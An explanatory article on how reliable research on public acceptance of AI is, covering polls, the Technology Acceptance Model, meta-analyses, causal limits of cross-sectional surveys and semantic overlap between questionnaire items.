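# How reliable is the research on public acceptance of AI?

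## What is public acceptance of AI, and how is it studied?

Public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people welcome AI systems, use them, or agree that others may use them. It is studied by psychologists, political scientists, information systems specialists, polling organisations, consultancies and governments. Most of the literature is recent. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies from 2011 to 2025, more than half of them published in 2023 or 2024. Governments and AI companies cite such research when they argue over what to regulate and what to release.

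Results from this research can seem to contradict each other. The US polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). In the survey, 49% said they use chatbots such as ChatGPT, and about a quarter of all adults said they use them daily. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults, but they were also the most pessimistic age group, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

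The two figures measure different things, though one could cite the first as evidence that Americans accept AI and the second as evidence that they reject it. The first covers what people say they do now, and the second covers what they expect for the whole country over two decades. Someone can draft emails with a chatbot every morning and still expect AI to put other people out of work. When Pew asked about AI's effect on respondents personally, the gap was much narrower, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

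### Four meanings of acceptance

Researchers use "acceptance" to mean a favourable attitude to AI, the intention to use it, actual use, or approval of its use in society.

An attitude is an evaluation. For example, Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 52% of US adults said in June 2026 that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. An intention is a statement about one's own future behaviour. *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health* (2025) measured acceptance this way in a German survey, using statements about whether respondents would like to try a psychological chatbot. Use is the behaviour itself, although most surveys record only what people report about it. The last meaning, acceptability, is the judgement that an AI system should be allowed or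 developed, whether or not one would use it oneself.

Researchers disagree on what "acceptance" means. Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023), in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?*, define it as the intention or willingness to use, buy or try something. *Recent Developments in Individual Difference Research to Inform the Adoption of AI* (2025) treats acceptance as an attitude and reserves "adoption" for actual use. Biały and colleagues observe that writers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the terms mean different things.

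The meaning of "acceptance" can shift even within a single paper. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) adopts an earlier definition of acceptance as willingness to use a technology. But its survey asked Swiss residents "how acceptable would it be for you" if an AI system made certain decisions, including whether to grant a loan or release a prisoner. Hardly anyone will ever use a prisoner-release system the way they use a chatbot. They can only approve or object, so the question is a good measure of acceptability but would be a poor basis for predicting sales.

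In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether certain possible AI systems should be developed and whether they would use them. They recruited the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and asked each one about five of ten systems. They scored a yes as 1 and a no as -1. An AI telemarketer averaged 0.26 for development and -0.08 for use, meaning about 63% supported developing it and 46% would use it. For an AI elementary school teacher, more people would use it (about 43%) than supported developing it (about 38%), but with 100 respondents a gap that small could easily be chance.

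Koenig (2025), as summarised in *Conditional Values* (2026), makes the related complaint that the field fails to distinguish between whether people will use AI themselves, whether they will hand decisions over to it, and whether they think it desirable for society. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who support a use of AI do not necessarily intend to use it themselves.

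### Three families of study

Much of the academic work consists of model-based questionnaire surveys. Researchers start from a theory of what makes people willing to use a technology, write several questions for each part of the theory, and estimate how strongly the parts are related. The usual theory is the Technology Acceptance Model, in which perceived usefulness and ease of use explain the intention to use a technology. In one study that Kelly and colleagues review, Andrews and colleagues (2021) sent an online questionnaire to 236 librarians in the United States and Canada. Librarians who expected AI to help them do their jobs, and who felt favourably about using it, were more inclined to adopt it.

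Each question or statement in such a questionnaire is called an item, and the belief or attitude that a group of items is meant to measure is called a construct. For example, Gnambs et al. (2025) built a nine-item scale of attitudes to AI, with three items each for work, healthcare and education, and tested it on 1,083 people in Germany. Researchers prefer several items to one because a respondent may misread a single question or answer it carelessly, and averaging the answers reduces the effect of such mistakes.

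They then look for correlations. A correlation is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship. Baumann and colleagues measured digital skill on three different scales and found correlations between 0.45 and 0.56, so people who scored high on one scale tended, with many exceptions, to score high on the others. A single questionnaire of this kind can show that two measures are associated, but not why. The librarians may want AI because they think it is useful, or they may call it useful because they already like it.

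Opinion polls measure prevalence, meaning how many people in a population hold a view. Pew's 49% and 40% are examples. Pollsters usually report the answers to each question separately, as percentages, and don't need a theory about what causes them. A repeated poll can also show change. Baumann and colleagues used the same questionnaire in early 2022 and in the summer of 2023, before and after ChatGPT's launch, and the share of answers calling an AI decision "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. This is decent evidence that opinion changed, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused the change, since much else happened in those 17 months.

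Researchers run experiments to find causes. They might write one piece of medical advice, tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that a doctor wrote it and the other half that an AI did, and compare the two groups' ratings. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average except for the label, so the label must have caused any reliable difference in the ratings. Many of these studies look for algorithm aversion, a preference for a human over an algorithm doing the same task, or for the opposite preference, algorithm appreciation. Castelo and colleagues, whose work Baumann and colleagues discuss, found that people trust algorithms less for more subjective tasks. An experiment can show what caused a difference among its own participants in its own scenario, but not what share of a country feels the same way.

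Nearly 60% of the studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed were surveys, and 12.4% were survey experiments. Most of the evidence on public acceptance therefore shows how common attitudes are or what they correlate with, including much of the evidence that people cite as if it explained why the public resists AI.

Most reported differences come with two statistics that readers often confuse. The first, statistical significance, is based on how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed if no true difference existed. By convention, researchers call a result significant when this would happen less than 5% of the time. The second, effect size, is how large the difference is. A common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual answers. In Mun and colleagues'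 study, AI for personal use, such as a nutrition planner, averaged 0.68 for development, and AI in professional roles averaged 0.18. The spread was about 0.87, so d is roughly 0.57, which most psychologists would call a medium effect.

A statistically significant difference can still be small. In Baumann and colleagues' second wave, people with university degrees rated AI decisions 0.148 points more acceptable, on a five-point scale, than people with advanced vocational or similar education. That difference is significant at the 5% level but is about a seventh of one step on the scale.

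### What respondents take "AI" to mean

Kelly and colleagues reviewed studies of AI acceptance to find out what they had in common. Their database search in September 2021 returned 7,912 records, which they narrowed to 60 articles with a total of 58,179 participants. Fifty of the articles relied on online questionnaires. Thirty-one did not define AI, and 38 did not report giving participants a definition.

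Of the 22 studies that did tell participants what they meant by AI, only seven used a written definition. The rest relied on videos, news articles or examples. The written definitions also differ. In a study of tourism services, Chi and colleagues (2020) told participants that AI devices can simulate human behaviour such as talking, walking and expressing emotions. Gansser and Reich (2021) described AI to 21,841 people in Germany as a computer's imitation of human abilities such as thinking and solving problems. The first definition suggests something like a robot at a hotel desk, while the second could cover almost any clever program. Baumann and colleagues took more care than most, describing AI as software that learns from data, listing everyday examples such as Siri and facial recognition, and telling respondents to leave out machines like Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

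This matters when comparing results. Suppose that 60% of one sample would use AI in healthcare, but only 40% of another would. The populations may differ, opinion may have changed between the surveys, or one group may have pictured a symptom checker and the other a robot surgeon. Without a definition of AI, there is no way to tell. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that people do picture different things. Asked which technology first came to mind, 29% of Americans named chatbots, 8% robots and science fiction, and 3% search engines. Kelly and colleagues' search closed a year before ChatGPT appeared, so the people in those 60 studies almost certainly did not have today's chatbots in mind.

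It is less certain how much this affects the results. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which Zhang and Dafoe found little difference in the answers whether they wrote "AI", "robots" or both. But that question was about which applications contain such technology, and the wording could still affect answers about approval. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving AI undefined may capture how people respond to it in ordinary life, where they aren't given a definition first. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026) showed participants definitions and pictures before any questions, and cautions that the answers reflect that framing and are not wholly unprompted. Defining AI makes a study's answers easier to interpret but harder to generalize beyond that study.

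### Four tests of a result

How much weight a finding on public acceptance deserves depends on whether the study measured what it was meant to measure, whom the researchers asked, whether other researchers find the same result, and whether the opposite result would have been published. These questions apply to a national poll as much as to a laboratory experiment.

Dreksler and colleagues find that surveys of general opinion about AI mostly lack established ways to measure the same construct across studies, and that few researchers have checked whether their measures work. In their database of AI surveys, about 88% of the questions concern what people know or believe about AI, and 7% concern behaviour.

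The choice of respondents matters most for estimates of prevalence. Researchers draw a probability sample at random from a list that covers the population, so everyone has a known chance of selection and researchers can calculate the likely error. An opt-in sample consists of volunteers, for instance from Prolific or a commercial online panel. Researchers can use quotas or weights to match an opt-in sample to the population on age, sex and education, but neither these adjustments nor a larger sample corrects for other differences between volunteers and the population. Among 112 studies for which Dreksler and colleagues had the information, 18% used probability samples, 39% used online samples with some adjustment, and 43% used online samples with none. Half of the 60 articles reviewed by Kelly and colleagues covered only particular groups, such as healthcare staff or managers.

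Replication means repeating a study with new participants to see whether the finding holds. When many studies exist, a meta-analysis combines their effect sizes into an average, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Kelly and colleagues instead counted results. Among studies that added attitudes to the Technology Acceptance Model, seven found that a favourable attitude predicted the intention to use AI, and four found no effect. This count does not show how large the effect is, and the four studies may have had too few participants to detect it. As of January 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no meta-analysis of public opinion on AI in general, though some existed for particular applications.

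Replication and meta-analysis can only draw on studies that people can see. Publication bias arises when studies with some results are more likely to appear than studies with others. Suppose ten teams test whether trust in AI predicts the intention to use it, six find that it does, and only those six publish their work. A reviewer would then find that all the available studies agree. Results from private research can also be missing. Dreksler and colleagues note that firms and political pollsters who survey opinion on AI generally keep their findings to themselves.

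## How does a technology-acceptance survey reach its conclusions?

Fred Davis set out the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems* (1985), when personal computers were spreading through offices. He built on the Theory of Reasoned Action, a general account of behaviour in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action. Marikyan and Papagiannidis (2023), in *Technology Acceptance Model*, explain that the older theory had no variables specific to technology, so Davis added two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is the belief that a system would improve one's performance at work. Perceived ease of use is the belief that using it would take no effort.

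Davis wrote survey items to measure two beliefs about a program, its usefulness and its ease of use, and tested them on 152 users of four computer programs. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology* (1989), he reported that usefulness correlated 0.63 with how much people said they used a program, and 0.85 with how much they predicted they would use one. The figures for ease of use were 0.45 and 0.59. His analysis suggested that ease of use might matter mainly because people find an easy program more useful.

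That study relied on self-reports. *User Acceptance of Computer Technology* (1989) tested the idea over 14 weeks. By the end, intention correlated 0.63 with usage, and usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intention. Ease of use had a small effect that faded over time. Variance explained, or R², is the share of the differences between people on one measure that a model can statistically account for from their other answers.

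TAM2 (2000) extended the model with influences on usefulness, such as a system's relevance to one's job, and TAM3 (2008) added influences on ease of use, such as anxiety about computers. These additions helped explain where the two beliefs come from but did little to improve predictions of intention. Marikyan and Papagiannidis report that TAM explains about 40% of the variance on average, TAM2 37% to 52% and TAM3 40% to 53%.

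By then TAM had many rivals. *User Acceptance of Information Technology* (Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues, 2003) compared eight models in four organisations, surveying employees three times over six months. The models explained between 17% and 53% of the variance in employees' intention to use the technology. The researchers merged them into the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), which explained 69% in the same data and 70% in two new organisations.

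Researchers who study AI usually keep TAM's core beliefs and add others. For example, *Modeling generative AI adoption in higher education* (2026) combines TAM with two psychological theories in a survey of 517 students at Jordanian universities.

### The models as equations

In its basic form, TAM consists of two equations:

intention = b1 × usefulness + b2 × ease of use + error

usefulness = b3 × ease of use + error

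Each b is a path coefficient, the estimated strength of one link. The error terms stand for everything the model leaves out. Researchers usually standardise the scores, so one unit is one standard deviation. If b1 is 0.4 and two people find a system equally easy to use, the one who rates its usefulness one standard deviation higher will score, on average, 0.4 standard deviations higher on intention.

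Ease of use is linked to intention directly (b2) and indirectly through usefulness (b3 × b1), so its total effect is b2 + b3 × b1.

UTAUT also has two main equations:

intention = c1 × performance expectancy + c2 × effort expectancy + c3 × social influence + error

use = c4 × intention + c5 × facilitating conditions + error

Performance expectancy and effort expectancy are similar to usefulness and ease of use. Social influence is the belief that people who matter to the respondent think he or she should use the system. Facilitating conditions are practical support such as training and technical help. The coefficients can vary with age, gender, experience and whether using the system is voluntary.

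Both models concern a person's own use. Neither has a term for acceptability, so even a perfect estimate of these coefficients would not show whether people want an AI system to be allowed.

### One study, step by step

Musyaffi, Baxtishodovich and colleagues (2024) followed the usual procedure in *New Challenges of Learning Accounting With Artificial Intelligence*. They sent an online questionnaire to all 161 students in six university classes after the students had used chatbots, grammar checkers and paraphrasing tools for accounting tasks, and 147 completed it. The response rate is excellent, but the results come from only six classes, in which every student had already used AI.

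The questionnaire had 27 items measuring seven constructs: usefulness, ease of use, intention, trust, satisfaction, the quality of the AI, and the student's own innovativeness. The researchers took most items from earlier studies, including the 2008 version of TAM for usefulness and ease of use. MeasuringU's *Measuring Usefulness* reproduces Davis's original scale, whose first item is about whether the product would help the respondent "accomplish tasks more quickly". Students chose among five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", though the article gives the scores as 1 to 4, presumably a misprint.

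The researchers then used partial least squares structural equation modelling (PLS-SEM), a method that has critics, to combine each student's answers on a construct into one score, a weighted sum of the items.

The next step was to check reliability, mainly with Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a construct's items correlate. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r, alpha equals k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r). Usefulness had four items and an alpha of 0.913, which implies an average correlation of about 0.72. All seven constructs passed the customary threshold of 0.7. A high alpha shows that students answered similar items similarly, but not that the items measure usefulness, since four near-copies of one badly chosen question would also score well.

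The researchers also checked that the constructs were distinct from one another, using a ratio that should stay below 0.9. The highest value, 0.843, was between satisfaction and intention.

Finally, the software estimated the path coefficients. Musyaffi and colleagues had stated 13 hypotheses, each predicting a positive link between two constructs, and counted a hypothesis as supported if its p-value was below 0.05. Eleven were supported. The model explained 60.7% of the variance in intention.

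One of the two links that failed was from ease of use to intention. Musyaffi and colleagues attribute this to students caring more about what AI can do for them than about how easy it is to use. But they also published the correlations between all the constructs, which are enough to solve the two equations of the basic TAM for the same students, and the result is different.

| Predictor of intention | Correlation with intention | Coefficient in basic TAM | Coefficient in the published model | p-value in the published model |
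|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.645 | 0.38 | 0.252 | 0.003 |
| Ease of use | 0.647 | 0.39 | 0.135 | 0.063 |
| Satisfaction | 0.733 | not included | 0.449 | below 0.001 |
| Trust | 0.478 | not included | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Variance explained | | 50% | 61% | |

In basic TAM, ease of use predicts intention as well as usefulness does. Its direct effect drops out of the published model because that model also includes satisfaction, and students who found AI easy to use were also more satisfied with it. The total effect of ease of use on intention in the published model, direct and indirect, is about 0.50, the largest of any construct, so "ease of use does not matter" is a poor summary of these data.

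One of the 11 supported hypotheses also appears to be wrong. Musyaffi and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.187 from trust to usefulness, which they take to mean that trust makes AI seem more useful. Recalculating the coefficients from their own correlations gives the same results for the other three predictors of usefulness, but −0.187 for trust, so a minus sign was probably lost. Among students who gave similar answers about quality, ease of use and innovativeness, those who trusted AI more found it slightly less useful. The article still offers a plausible explanation for a positive link, which shows how easily researchers can explain a result in either direction.

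The article ends by advising lecturers to bring AI into their teaching, set clear limits on its use, and build students' familiarity with technology through routine practice. Musyaffi and colleagues also infer that satisfaction is high and that students will go on using AI. Path coefficients cannot support that inference, because they describe differences between students, not the general level of their answers. If every student had answered one point lower on every item, each coefficient would be the same.

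### What the pooled studies report

A sample of 147 is small, but there are now hundreds of such surveys, and several teams have combined them. *A Meta-analysis of College Students' Intention to Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) pools 27 studies of students. *Faculty Acceptance of Generative AI in Higher Education* (Alotaibi, 2026) pools ten studies of university teachers, with 3,006 respondents. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* (Santini, Bui and colleagues, 2026) pools 30 studies with 14,037 respondents in 16 countries. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) covers 119 PLS-SEM studies, all published in 2026, with 11 to 20 studies for each link.

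| Meta-analysis | Usefulness and intention | Ease of use and intention | Variation between studies beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diao and colleagues | r = 0.389 | r = 0.231 | above 75% |
| Alotaibi | r = 0.26 | smaller | 71–94% |
| Santini and colleagues | r = 0.558 | r = 0.489 | above 90% for most links |
| *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* | path = 0.33 | path = 0.21 | 80–99% |

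In the pooled estimates that include both, attitude correlates more strongly with intention than usefulness does. Diao and colleagues put the correlation between attitude and intention at 0.576, and Santini and colleagues put it at 0.578. Alotaibi found a correlation of 0.40 between usefulness and teachers' attitudes. *Understanding factors influencing AI adoption in education* (2025), which pooled 17 studies, found positive links among ease of use, usefulness, attitude and intention, and describes the technology acceptance model (TAM) as robust.

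The sign of the links is consistent, and usefulness generally has a stronger link than ease of use, as Davis found in 1989. The size of the links is much less certain. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.26 means that someone in the top half for usefulness has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for intention. At 0.558, the chance is about 69%. A university deciding whether to persuade its staff that AI is useful would want to know which figure applies to them.

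The last column of the table suggests that no single figure describes the strength of a path across all studies. I² is the share of the variation between studies that chance does not explain, and here that share is more than half. In *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education*, the confidence interval for the path from usefulness to intention is 0.25 to 0.41, but this covers only the uncertainty about the average. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's true effect should fall, included zero for four of the six paths. Some of the variation is regional. The path from ease of use to intention was 0.09 in Chinese samples and 0.29 elsewhere.

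Where a study reported only a positive regression coefficient, Diao and colleagues estimated the correlation by adding 0.05 to it. For ease of use in the study by Musyaffi and colleagues, this rule would turn 0.135 into 0.185, when the actual correlation is 0.647. A regression coefficient, unlike a correlation, depends on what else is in the model. The rule may be one reason why Diao and colleagues' averages are lower than those of Santini and colleagues, although Santini and colleagues also converted some statistics.

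Four of these five meta-analyses are about education, so they offer little evidence about patients, drivers, or people whose bank uses AI to assess their loans.

### What one questionnaire cannot show

All ten studies that Alotaibi pooled were cross-sectional, meaning that the researchers questioned each person once. Santini and colleagues note that this design is common in research on ChatGPT too. Early TAM researchers often used a better design. Venkatesh and colleagues, for example, returned to the same employees over six months.

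Students, like the librarians in the earlier example, may call AI useful because they are already drawn to it, and the equations cannot show which comes first. For the students in Musyaffi and colleagues' study, TAM, which treats usefulness as a cause of intention, gives a coefficient of 0.38. Reversing the direction, so that intention is a cause of usefulness, gives 0.35. Each version has three coefficients to fit the three correlations among ease of use, usefulness and intention, so both reproduce the correlations exactly, and more data of this kind could not distinguish them.

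A third factor could also produce both answers. Imagine 200 people, of whom 100 have used a chatbot before. Of these, 80% call chatbots useful and 80% intend to use one next month. Among the other 100, both figures are 20%. Within each group, the two answers are unrelated. In the whole sample, 100 people call chatbots useful and 68 of them intend to use one, compared with 32 of the 100 who do not. The correlation is 0.36, within the range of the published averages. Yet the belief has no effect on the intention, so a campaign to convince people that chatbots are useful would not change how many intend to use one.

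Researchers can measure prior use and adjust for it, which in this example would remove the correlation. But they can only adjust for what they have measured. General enthusiasm for technology, a persuasive teacher or a subject that suits chatbots could also produce a correlation.

Prior use may not be the cause in practice. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations between November 2023 and January 2024. Workers who had used ChatGPT thought it could halve their working time in 32.6% of their tasks, compared with 30.6% among those who had never used it.

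The same researchers also tested whether changing people's beliefs changes their behaviour. They told a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them on their tasks. This changed the workers' own estimates, and the change was still there two weeks later. But it had little effect on their intentions to use ChatGPT and none on how much they used it in those two weeks. Among these workers, estimated time savings correlated 0.27 with intended use, close to Alotaibi's average for usefulness. An ordinary acceptance survey of them would probably have found the usual positive link and led to a recommendation to tell workers about the benefits.

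Two weeks is a short time, and saving time is only one way of being useful. Workers also faced practical obstacles: among those who saw large savings but did not plan to use ChatGPT, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted it. UTAUT, the successor to TAM, covers such obstacles under facilitating conditions, so the result is stronger evidence against basic TAM than against UTAUT. This is one experiment from the first year or so of ChatGPT, but it is far better evidence on this question than another cross-sectional survey would be.

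Many articles describe survey results in causal language. Erlangga, Sarwanto and Harlita (2026) gave a questionnaire to 292 Indonesian students and reported that generative AI tools have a "direct positive effect" of 0.920 on learning performance. The study did not randomly assign students to use them, so this result cannot show that the tools improved learning. A coefficient that close to 1 also suggests that the questions about AI tools and those about learning performance may have measured nearly the same thing.

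### Has generative AI outgrown the model?

The best argument for TAM is that it is short and works in many settings. Two beliefs and about a dozen items are enough to compare word processors, e-mail and chatbots on the same scale. *Perceived Usefulness, Ease of Use, and Usage of Information Technology*, an early replication, found Davis's scales reliable and valid among 118 people in ten organisations who used voice mail and e-mail, and among 73 users of programs such as WordPerfect. *Predicting User Intentions* compared TAM with the theory of planned behaviour, a more detailed rival, and found that TAM predicted intention slightly better and was easier to apply. It also found that TAM gives only very general information about users' opinions, so a developer can learn from it that people prefer useful software but not what to change.

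*Dialectic Antidotes to Critics of the Technology Acceptance Model* defends TAM, arguing that researchers can meet the main criticisms by refining the concepts, improving the methods and replicating the results. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how people answer questions about their intentions, since the 2026 meta-analyses show that the model's old links still appear with generative AI.

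Critics mostly object to what the model leaves out. Mogaji, Viglia and colleagues, in *Is it the end of the Technology Acceptance Model*, write about hotels and tourism, where managers, staff and guests all affect whether a technology is adopted. They argue that TAM considers one person at a time, treats adoption as static, and relies on self-reports. These criticisms apply to other technologies, such as e-mail, as much as to AI.

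Santini and colleagues raise a problem more specific to AI. A chatbot can seem more like a social partner than a tool, and people may respond to it with anxiety, or with distrust after seeing it make a mistake. They could not test how much these factors matter, because too few of their 30 studies had measured them consistently. Their meta-analysis therefore shows that researchers have usually measured usefulness and ease of use, but not that these two factors are enough to explain acceptance of ChatGPT.

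Generative AI is also hard to rate with a single usefulness score. Davis's users rated particular programs, and a program such as a spreadsheet has a fairly definite job. Musyaffi and colleagues grouped chatbots, grammar checkers and paraphrasing tools together as "AI". Humlum and Vestergaard instead asked about separate tasks, and the typical worker expected ChatGPT to halve the time for about a third of them. Someone who finds AI excellent for drafting letters and useless for checking accounts has no good way to answer a general question about whether it is useful at work. Averaging four such answers would hide that difference, which an employer needs to know about.

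## Do the correlations come from people's attitudes or from the questionnaire?

Acceptance surveys cannot show whether believing AI is useful causes people to use it, and part of each correlation they report may come from the questionnaire rather than from people's attitudes. One possible source is semantic overlap, or similarity in meaning between items. Someone who agrees that AI improves their work will almost certainly agree that AI is useful in their job, because the two statements mean nearly the same thing. Another is common method variance, which arises because the same person answers every item, usually on the same scale and in one sitting. A respondent who tends to tick "agree" will score high on both usefulness and intention, whatever they think of AI.

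### Rebuilding TAM from newspapers

Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, tested how much of TAM they could reproduce without survey respondents. They used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that estimates how similar two texts are in meaning, based on which documents their words appear in.

They began with two collections of articles from 1998 to 2007. One held 84,836 articles from business publications such as *The Wall Street Journal* and *Forbes*, and the other held 162,929 from general newspapers such as *The New York Times*. Larsen and two other researchers had gathered them for a project on chief executives, so the articles had no particular connection with technology acceptance.

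For each collection, Gefen and Larsen counted how often every word appeared in every article, giving less weight to common words. They compressed the resulting table into a list of 500 numbers for each word. Words that appear in similar articles get similar lists, even if they never appear together. They then took 15 items based on Davis's 1989 study (six on usefulness, six on ease of use and three on intention) and added up the lists for the words in each item. This gave 500 numbers per item, which they analysed much as if they were answers from 500 people.

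The results looked like those of an ordinary TAM survey. Gefen and Larsen dropped four items that did not fit cleanly into one group, as TAM researchers often do, and the rest fell into three groups that matched the three constructs. Usefulness and ease of use explained 53% of the variance in intention in both collections, more than the 40% or so that TAM explains on average among real respondents. Usefulness was the stronger predictor, with coefficients of 0.81 and 0.73, compared with 0.12 and 0.15 for ease of use. Ease of use strongly predicted usefulness. Davis had found much the same pattern.

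The wording of the items makes some of this less surprising. The three intention items are one sentence with different answer options, so they were bound to group together. That sentence is about using a program "on my job", and all six usefulness items also mention the respondent's job.

A second test gave a more mixed result. Gefen and Larsen took the items from a 2003 survey about buying books and CDs online, which Gefen had co-written. Its two intention items, about paying by credit card and giving the vendor information, share few words with the other items. The table compares the path coefficients from the shoppers' real answers with those from the articles.

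| Path | Survey answers | Business articles | General newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of use to usefulness | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Usefulness to intention | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Ease of use to intention | 0.31 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| Variance in intention explained | 67% | 2% | 0% |

The articles reproduced the link between ease of use and usefulness almost exactly, but not the links to intention. Shared words may again be part of the reason, since every ease-of-use and usefulness item in that survey mentions "the website". So the finding that newspaper articles can reproduce TAM is strong for one of its three links, but for the other two it depends on how researchers word the intention questions.

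Gefen and Larsen do not conclude that TAM is only a matter of wording. They report that the shoppers' answers fitted the model significantly better than the articles did, and that TAM survived a statistical control for wording. For this control, they fitted the model to the shoppers' answers again, but set the strength of the link between each item and its construct to the value from the articles. If wording alone determined the answers, this should have made little difference.

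With the newspaper values, the model's misfit rose from 62.82 to 138.32, far more than chance would explain. For the business articles, Gefen and Larsen report a rise of 67.21, but they give the misfit as 71.11, a rise of only 8.29. One of the two figures must be wrong, and a rise of 8.29 could easily be chance. The control also concerns how items group into constructs, not the paths between constructs. The table gives better evidence that people's answers add something, because usefulness predicts intention among the shoppers but hardly at all in the articles.

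### Predicting the results of other surveys

Other models besides TAM have this problem. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used latent semantic analysis and a dictionary-based algorithm to predict the results of questionnaires that Norwegian employees had answered about leadership, motivation and work. They report that the algorithms explained 60% to 86% of the variance in response patterns.

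A leadership questionnaire with 45 items has 990 pairs of items, and each pair has a correlation in the survey and a similarity score from the text. The percentage is the share of the variation in those correlations that the similarity scores account for, not a measure of how well the algorithms predicted any person's answers. Wording alone accounted for 79% among 1,649 employees of a financial company, 53% among 255 at a government research agency, and 47% among 981 in the armed forces.

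The figures rose to 86%, 68% and 87% when Arnulf and colleagues also included each item's scale in the regression. But a regression with that information can fit a separate average for each pair of scales, so it reproduces the average correlations exactly, whatever the items mean. The algorithms also could not distinguish "It is raining" from "It is not raining", so the researchers added some of the minus signs themselves, based on leadership theory. The lower figures, from 47% to 79%, are therefore the fairer estimate, but even these come from regressions fitted to the same correlations they were meant to predict.

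When 5,332 business students took a personality test, wording explained only 0.4% of the variation. Arnulf and colleagues had expected this, because test designers deliberately choose items that don't paraphrase one another. The overlap in meaning between questions therefore depends on how researchers write them.

Hommel and Arslan (2025) ran a stricter test in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*. They trained a language model on correlations from past surveys and published its predictions for a new set of 246 items before they collected any answers. The items covered personality, mental health, work and social attitudes, and included a scale of attitudes to AI in defence. They then surveyed Americans online and kept the answers of 387.

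Accuracy here means the correlation between the predicted and observed correlations, adjusted for chance error in the survey. It was 0.59 for the 30,135 pairs of items and 0.84 for pairs of whole scales, so the predictions accounted for about 35% and 71% of the variance, respectively. Hommel and Arslan had planned to publish all their predictions and code in advance, but because of a misunderstanding they posted only the item predictions, so the result for scales is slightly less secure.

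The model did worst on attitude items, with an accuracy of 0.34 before the adjustment for chance error. Hommel and Arslan attribute this partly to weaker correlations between attitude items, which leave less variation to predict. But acceptance research is about attitudes, so the headline accuracy probably overstates how well the model would predict a survey about AI.

### What it means to predict a result before asking anyone

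Even an accurate prediction of this kind only describes how answers correlate. Arnulf and colleagues point out that nobody can know in advance how a person will rate a statement such as "I like to work here", but someone who agrees with it will probably also agree that they do not want to quit. Similarly, an algorithm might predict that people who find chatbots useful intend to use them, but not whether those people make up 10% or 90% of the population.

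When the wording of the questions already predicts a correlation, finding that correlation is weaker evidence for a theory. Suppose the text alone suggests a correlation of 0.5 between two scales, and a survey of 300 students then finds 0.5. The researchers will usually test this against a correlation of zero, reject zero, and count the result as support for their theory. But a reader of the questionnaire could have expected the result without the theory. Arnulf and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the null hypothesis of no relationship with a "semantic hypothesis", the relationship that the wording implies.

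*Measuring the menu, not the food* (2024), a review of such studies, comes close to claiming that the correlations are not about people at all. It argues that relationships between psychological variables are often semantic, and that researchers have measured how people represent the world instead of the world itself. Its own example shows a problem with this argument. Latent semantic analysis rates "The lawn is wet" as closer to "It is raining" than to "The sun is shining". But people write about rain and wet lawns together partly because rain makes lawns wet, so a text can predict a correlation because it records a fact.

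Gefen and Larsen make a similar point about TAM. Newspapers may link ease of use with usefulness because people already know that easy tools are more useful. In that case the survey correlation is real, but the survey is weak evidence for it.

Ma and Powell (2025) show in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* that a model can also predict correlations between statements that do not resemble each other. They asked 376 American adults to rate 64 statements about politics and society. People who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society, with a correlation of 0.58. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated the correlations between all the statements, and its estimates correlated 0.77 with the real ones, or 0.72 for pairs with dissimilar wording. Presumably, GPT-4o had learned from its training text which opinions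 Americans tend to hold together, so its estimates reflected knowledge about people and not only similarities in wording.

The same applies to Hommel and Arslan's model, which they trained on other people's survey answers. Without that training, the underlying language model reached an accuracy of only 0.33 on the new items. So a correct prediction from text shows that the result was foreseeable, but not that the two items mean the same thing. To find out why it was foreseeable, one has to read the items.

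Another reply is that shared meaning is a sign of good measurement. This is right about items within one construct, which are supposed to be near-synonyms. Davis had people sort his items into groups before he used them in a survey, and when an algorithm finds the same groups using newspaper text, that is mild confirmation that he wrote them well. Gefen and Larsen say they mean to praise TAM's methodology. But this defence does not apply to overlap between constructs. If the items on usefulness and the items on intention partly paraphrase each other, a path from one construct to the other partly reflects people giving consistent answers to similar questions.

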